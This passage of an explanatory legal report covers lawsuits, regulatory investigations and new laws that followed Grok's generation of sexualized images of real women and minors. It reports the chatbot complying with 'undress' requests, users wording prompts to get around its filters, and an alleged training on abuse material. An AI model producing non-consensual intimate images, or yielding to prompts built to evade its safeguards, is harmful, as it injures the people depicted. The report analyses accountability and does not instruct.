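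The Commission had published no preliminary findings about Grok by early December. Preliminary findings are roughly the EU's equivalent of Ofcom's provisional notice. The company can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission may then issue a decision with a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission opened a case against Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024 but did not announce preliminary findings until 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that pace X would not receive preliminary findings on Grok until the autumn of 2028, though one case is a weak guide to another.

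The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual risk reports X gave the Commission before the scandal mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. X might argue that the chatbot belongs to another company. Vergnolle concludes from corporate law and how the services fit together that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's own service or a "related system" that X had to assess.

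The third report is the most damaging for X. It covers July 2024 to June 2025, according to X's summary (X, 2025), and by May 2025 users were already asking the Grok account to undress women. The two earlier reports are easier to excuse on this point because Grok could not yet make pictures.

Vergnolle also found that, in its reports, X treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of age checks and children's access to the platform. In one report, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item." xAI had also left the Grok account out of its privacy assessment, so neither company's documents seem to have covered the product that caused most of the problems.

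Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the DSA here, where illegality is least in doubt, it has little hope of enforcing it against disinformation or addictive design. The case may be harder than Vergnolle suggests, because the argument treats all 23,000 images of apparent children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate as CSAM, which the estimate did not establish. The Commission probably has a stronger case on the failure to assess Grok, which does not depend on classifying images.

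### Privacy regulators and French prosecutors

Data protection law does not have the gap that stopped Ofcom, because it applies to any company that handles personal data, including photographs of identifiable people. The UK's Information Commissioner opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. The investigations cover how the companies developed and deployed Grok, whether they used personal data lawfully, and whether they had safeguards against harmful edited images. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry under EU data protection law later that month.

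Canada's Privacy Commissioner announced the finding against the companies on 11 June, despite their defence that users had got round Grok's filters.

The French case is criminal. Ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors on 2 January, calling it "manifestly illegal." Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over its algorithms and alleged fraudulent extraction of data, and they widened the investigation to include sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. On 3 February their cybercrime unit searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors said absences would not stop the investigation.

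Police can also pursue users. Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok-generated images by early March, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material.

### The free speech dispute

On 9 January the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he had asked for "all options to be on the table," which many people took to include a ban on X. Musk replied that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship" and called it fascist. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US Congress, called for sanctions against the UK if it banned X. Canada's AI minister said the next day that his government was not considering a ban.

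Ofcom replies that it does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove. It judges whether they have taken appropriate steps against content that is already illegal, and the Act does not require X to restrict what people see in other countries. That is a good answer on fines and safety duties. A rule against publishing fake nude pictures of a stranger still lets people say whatever they like about that person. The pictures can also discourage speech. When the musician in Rio de Janeiro protested publicly, more users asked Grok to undress her.

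The case for blocking X altogether is weaker, because a block would cut off a great deal of lawful argument and news to stop one feature that X could switch off itself. Ofcom has said that the law sets a high bar for blocking, and that it would not routinely ask for a block because of the effect on freedom of expression. The three Asian governments blocked Grok rather than X, which took less away from people, although those who used the chatbot for harmless purposes still lost access to it.

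The dispute also affects enforcement in Brussels. The US government has joined X's attempt to overturn a separate €120 million DSA fine over transparency, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. While contesting the fine, X has offered changes to its service to comply, and the Commission accepted them in July 2026, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported.

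### New laws against nudification

Sharing a non-consensual intimate image, including an AI-made one, was already a crime in the UK. Since 6 February 2026, creating or requesting one has also been a crime. The ban on requests matters for Grok because its users type a request and the model makes the picture. It covers people who use Grok in private, where the Online Safety Act mostly does not apply. But it is aimed at the person making the request and does not require xAI to build a safer product.

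The British government also announced in January that it would ban nudification tools. That plan seems to have become law, since in October the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for police on "new offences" covering such tools. The offences target suppliers as well as makers. It is less clear whether they cover Grok, which can produce intimate images but most people would not call an intimate image generator.

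The EU's ban addresses that problem directly. It has applied since 2 December 2026 as an addition to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text. It prohibits AI systems that make realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts," or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider can break the ban in either of two ways:

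- Making such material is the system's intended purpose, as with a dedicated nudify app.
- The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people report.

The second test can clearly apply to a general-purpose tool like Grok. After January 2026, xAI could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable, so the dispute would be over whether its current safeguards are adequate. The tests from January cannot settle that. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of measures expected under the law. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Users break the ban only if they use a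 system for the purpose of making such material.

But the ban would probably have missed many of the pictures that caused the outcry. Most of what the Grok account posted seems to have shown women in bikinis or underwear, and the law does not cover edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change sexually explicit activity. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), and these may clarify the boundary. In the spring of 2026, Canadian MPs tried to deal with the same problem by adding "nearly nude" images to a bill on sexual deepfakes. They voted down a broader proposal to include humiliating pictures, such as those of a person covered in blood or bruises.

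Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced the DSA. The ban adds to the DSA because it applies to xAI as the provider of Grok, while the DSA duties in the Commission's investigation fall on X. But the ban also depends on enforcement. Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reported that, on the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta to explain how nudification apps reach people through their services. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

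## Who do the lawsuits hold responsible, the company or its users?

The people and governments suing xAI blame the company, while xAI blames the users and has sued some of them. No court seems to have decided who is responsible. Most rulings up to early December 2026 dealt with which court should hear a case, whether victims could stay anonymous, or whether Minnesota could enforce a new ban while xAI challenged it.

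The plaintiffs say that xAI designed and marketed a product that makes sexualized images of real people, and that the harm therefore comes from a defect or an unfair business practice. xAI says that it forbids such use. After two states sued in November, the company blamed "bad actors" for the misuse and described its own response as prompt, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, an Associated Press report. It added that individuals who try to make this material should face prosecution. X and xAI told Canadian investigators that they learned of the problem on 28 December, and the first restriction on the Grok account came on 8 January, so "prompt" overstates how quickly they acted. Both sides could be partly right, because a court can hold a user liable for making a picture and a company liable for selling an unsafe tool.

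### Claims about the product's design

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026 over sexualized pictures of her. She claims that Grok is a public nuisance and "unreasonably dangerous as designed," according to The Verge. The case moved to federal court the same day. Within days, a judge there refused her an emergency order against xAI, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026).

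A proposed class action followed on 23 January in federal court in San José, California. It began with one anonymous plaintiff and now has four. The claims include design defect, negligence, public nuisance and unfair competition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. The first plaintiff says she posted a photo of herself fully clothed and found the next day that Grok had used it to make and post a picture of her in a revealing bikini.

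Her complaint alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data, and that Grok could not have made the deepfakes if xAI had done so. The second claim is doubtful for a bikini picture, because a model could learn to make one from ordinary beach photographs. Refusing the request would have been a more relevant safeguard.

Design claims often depend on whether a safer design was available. Reuters' January tests help the plaintiffs because three rival chatbots refused the requests that Grok accepted. xAI's later restrictions may help them less than expected, because federal rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove an earlier defect. xAI could also argue that a chatbot is not a "product". A federal court in Florida rejected that argument in a 2025 case against Character Technologies, a chatbot company,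 according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Other courts do not have to follow that ruling.

Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in the San José court on 16 March, alleging that someone had used xAI's technology to turn real photographs of them into CSAM. Their suit has 13 counts, according to FindLaw, and relies on CSAM laws and California's unfair competition law. They want to represent a class they estimate at thousands of minors. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), allege that xAI profited partly by licensing its technology to other companies' apps.

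The teenagers may find it hardest to prove that xAI's model made the pictures. They first alleged that it powered the app the perpetrator had used (Michigan Public, March 2026). In July they added Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant, alleging in an amended complaint that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools" (Michigan Public, July 2026). An app can use more than one company's model, but the teenagers would have to show that xAI's was used to make the pictures of them. The case now has five child plaintiffs, and two Arkansas families sued xAI separately in July over images of their daughters.

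### Does Section 230 protect xAI?

Section 230, a 1996 US law, gives online services broad protection by barring courts from treating them as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Goldman's *Section 230 Ends Lawsuit by Twitter Premium Subscriber* describes a ruling that protected X after it left up an anonymous user's post about the plaintiff. The court said it made no difference whether the plaintiff had told X that the post was harmful.

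But a service has no such protection for information it helped to create. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it (Tushnet 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). In the Ninth Circuit, the group of federal courts that includes California's, a website loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In March 2026 a California court applied that test to fraudulent advertisements on Meta's services and let several claims proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had helped to develop the advertisements. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the court set no fixed rule, and that an earlier ruling found X could use generative AI to moderate posts without losing its protection.

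St. Clair's complaint anticipates a Section 230 defence by stating, "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation." xAI could reply that Grok was only a tool because the user chose the photograph and asked for the change. That reply looks weak when the woman in the original photograph is clothed, because the model added the part that makes the image harmful.

X may have a better Section 230 defence than xAI. If someone makes a picture in the Grok app and posts it on X, the user has provided it to X, much as in the case Goldman describes. X might even argue that pictures from the Grok account came from another company, xAI. No court appears to have ruled yet on how Section 230 applies to Grok's images.

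### The dispute over where to sue

xAI has spent much of its effort on trying to move the cases to Texas. Since November 2024, X's terms have told users to sue in the Northern District of Texas, which does not include the company's headquarters in Bastrop. In KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this "a form of judge shopping." The choice could affect the outcome as well as the travel costs, since the Ninth Circuit's test for Section 230 does not bind courts in Texas.

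St. Clair has been losing the argument over where her case should be heard. On the day she sued, xAI filed its own suit in Texas, alleging that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York. Her lawyers called that "jurisdictional bullying." In July the New York judge refused to delay the transfer of her case to Texas while she asked an appeals court to stop it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). In August xAI asked the Texas court to let its suit against her continue.

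The San José class action has gone better for the plaintiffs. xAI argued that three of them had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about the terms and had kept using X. The fourth is not alleged to use X, and the images in that plaintiff's case never appeared there. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen. xAI also wanted the case paused because of related criminal proceedings. In September the judge declined to pause or move the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He had already let the plaintiffs keep their names secret.

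The British MP Jess Asato avoided that argument by suing in London. Her High Court claim, filed in June, is for misuse of private information. English courts ask whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy and weigh that against freedom of expression. They have accepted that false information can be private. Such a claim could suit deepfakes well, because Asato would not have to prove that Grok was defective. No judgment has been reported.

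### Consumer protection suits

State officials began pressing xAI while the images were still spreading. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating on 14 January whether xAI had broken state law, and 35 attorneys general wrote to the company on 23 January asking it to stop allowing sexual deepfakes. Baltimore sued in March, saying that xAI had violated consumer protections. Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar suits on 23 November against SpaceX, X, SpaceXSI and other Musk companies.

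One of the two main allegations in Virginia's suit, filed in a state court in Richmond, is about design, according to Rankin. The state says the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product, and that limiting image-making to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable." As evidence, it cites Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions xAI gives the model, which allegedly told Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content.

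The other allegation is deception. Virginia says X made false or misleading statements in January about stopping edits of real people in revealing clothes, when users could still make such pictures in the Grok app and on its website. The companies can reply that the announcement was literally true because it named only the Grok account. But a literally true statement can still mislead consumers, and most readers would probably have thought the problem was solved. Section 230 is also less likely to protect the companies here, because the statements were X's own.

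Both suits draw heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence so far, though they could produce some if the states obtain company records. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, an order against further violations and the surrender of any profits from them. The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. It would be $250,000 if the violations were a hundred misleading statements, but $250 million if they were a hundred thousand images.

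### The allegation about training data

On 26 August a survivor of childhood sexual abuse filed another proposed class action. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material, including images of her own abuse, and that Grok then generated new sexually explicit images with her likeness. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) reports that this appears to be the first publicly reported suit to make the allegation.

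In support, the complaint cites xAI's terms, which it says treat public posts on X and Grok's own output as training data by default. Illegal material that users posted or Grok generated could therefore have entered the training data, and deleting the files later would not remove their influence from a trained model. The terms don't prove that illegal material was included, since xAI could have filtered the data. Grok's output can't prove it alone either, because an image model can combine things it learned separately, and a user may have uploaded a photograph. The best evidence would be xAI's training records. xAI does not appear to have answered the allegation publicly.

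### xAI's suits against users

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to generate CSAM in breach of its terms of service and had written his prompts to get around its safeguards. It wants damages and a permanent court order against him. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that apparently no AI company had previously sued a user over its own model's output. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that xAI had brought at least three such suits against users by late November.

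These are contract claims, so to win, xAI has to show that the user agreed to its terms and broke them. It does not have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Proving that the user agreed may be difficult. On 13 August, a San José judge in an unrelated privacy case held that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen had not shown xAI's terms clearly enough to bind a user, according to PPC Land. Other users may have seen different screens.

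xAI also says that it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026. It counts 73,604 reports that it sent to the US clearinghouse for suspected child exploitation, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and says that these led to at least 244 arrests. These figures come from TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). They suggest that xAI does pursue offenders. But US law requires online companies to report apparent CSAM that they know about, and the total does not reveal how often Grok refused the request and how often it made the image.

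### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act also deals mainly with individual offenders. Anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image without consent faces up to two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

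St. Clair considered suing under the Act, but it gives victims no right to sue. It would also have been hard to apply to the events of January, because the removal duty had not yet started and most bikini pictures would probably not count as "intimate." The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, but on X the user typed a request and the Grok account published the result. Prosecutors could argue that the user caused the publication. To convict xAI, they would have to show that the company knowingly published the image, which is difficult when software posts thousands an hour.

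### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban

Minnesota has tried to make the company directly responsible. Its law, in force from 1 August 2026, bars website operators and software developers from letting people make realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original image did not. The penalty can reach $500,000 for each "access, download, or use." xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. xAI calculates that 100,000 images would cost a company $50 billion.

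Some of xAI's objections are good. The law has no exemption for companies that try in good faith to prevent misuse, and it covers pictures even when the person shown has consented to them, according to Fortune (2026). Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that it could even cover people editing photographs of themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but opposed the final one. The US Justice Department has also sided with xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

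Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the Minnesota law, most recently on 4 September. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited nearly three months to sue, but he did not decide the First Amendment question. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it gives little indication of who will win.

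The question of who creates the images is also awkward for both sides in this case. Minnesota argues that Grok Imagine is a tool and that only its users create content, which is close to what xAI would need to argue under Section 230. If xAI instead claimed the images as its own protected speech, it would strengthen St. Clair's argument that xAI creates them. So far, xAI has avoided this by describing them in its complaint as images and videos "that users create" and objecting that the law restricts those users' speech. Minnesota replies that xAI cannot speak for people whose conduct it forbids and whom it has begun to sue.
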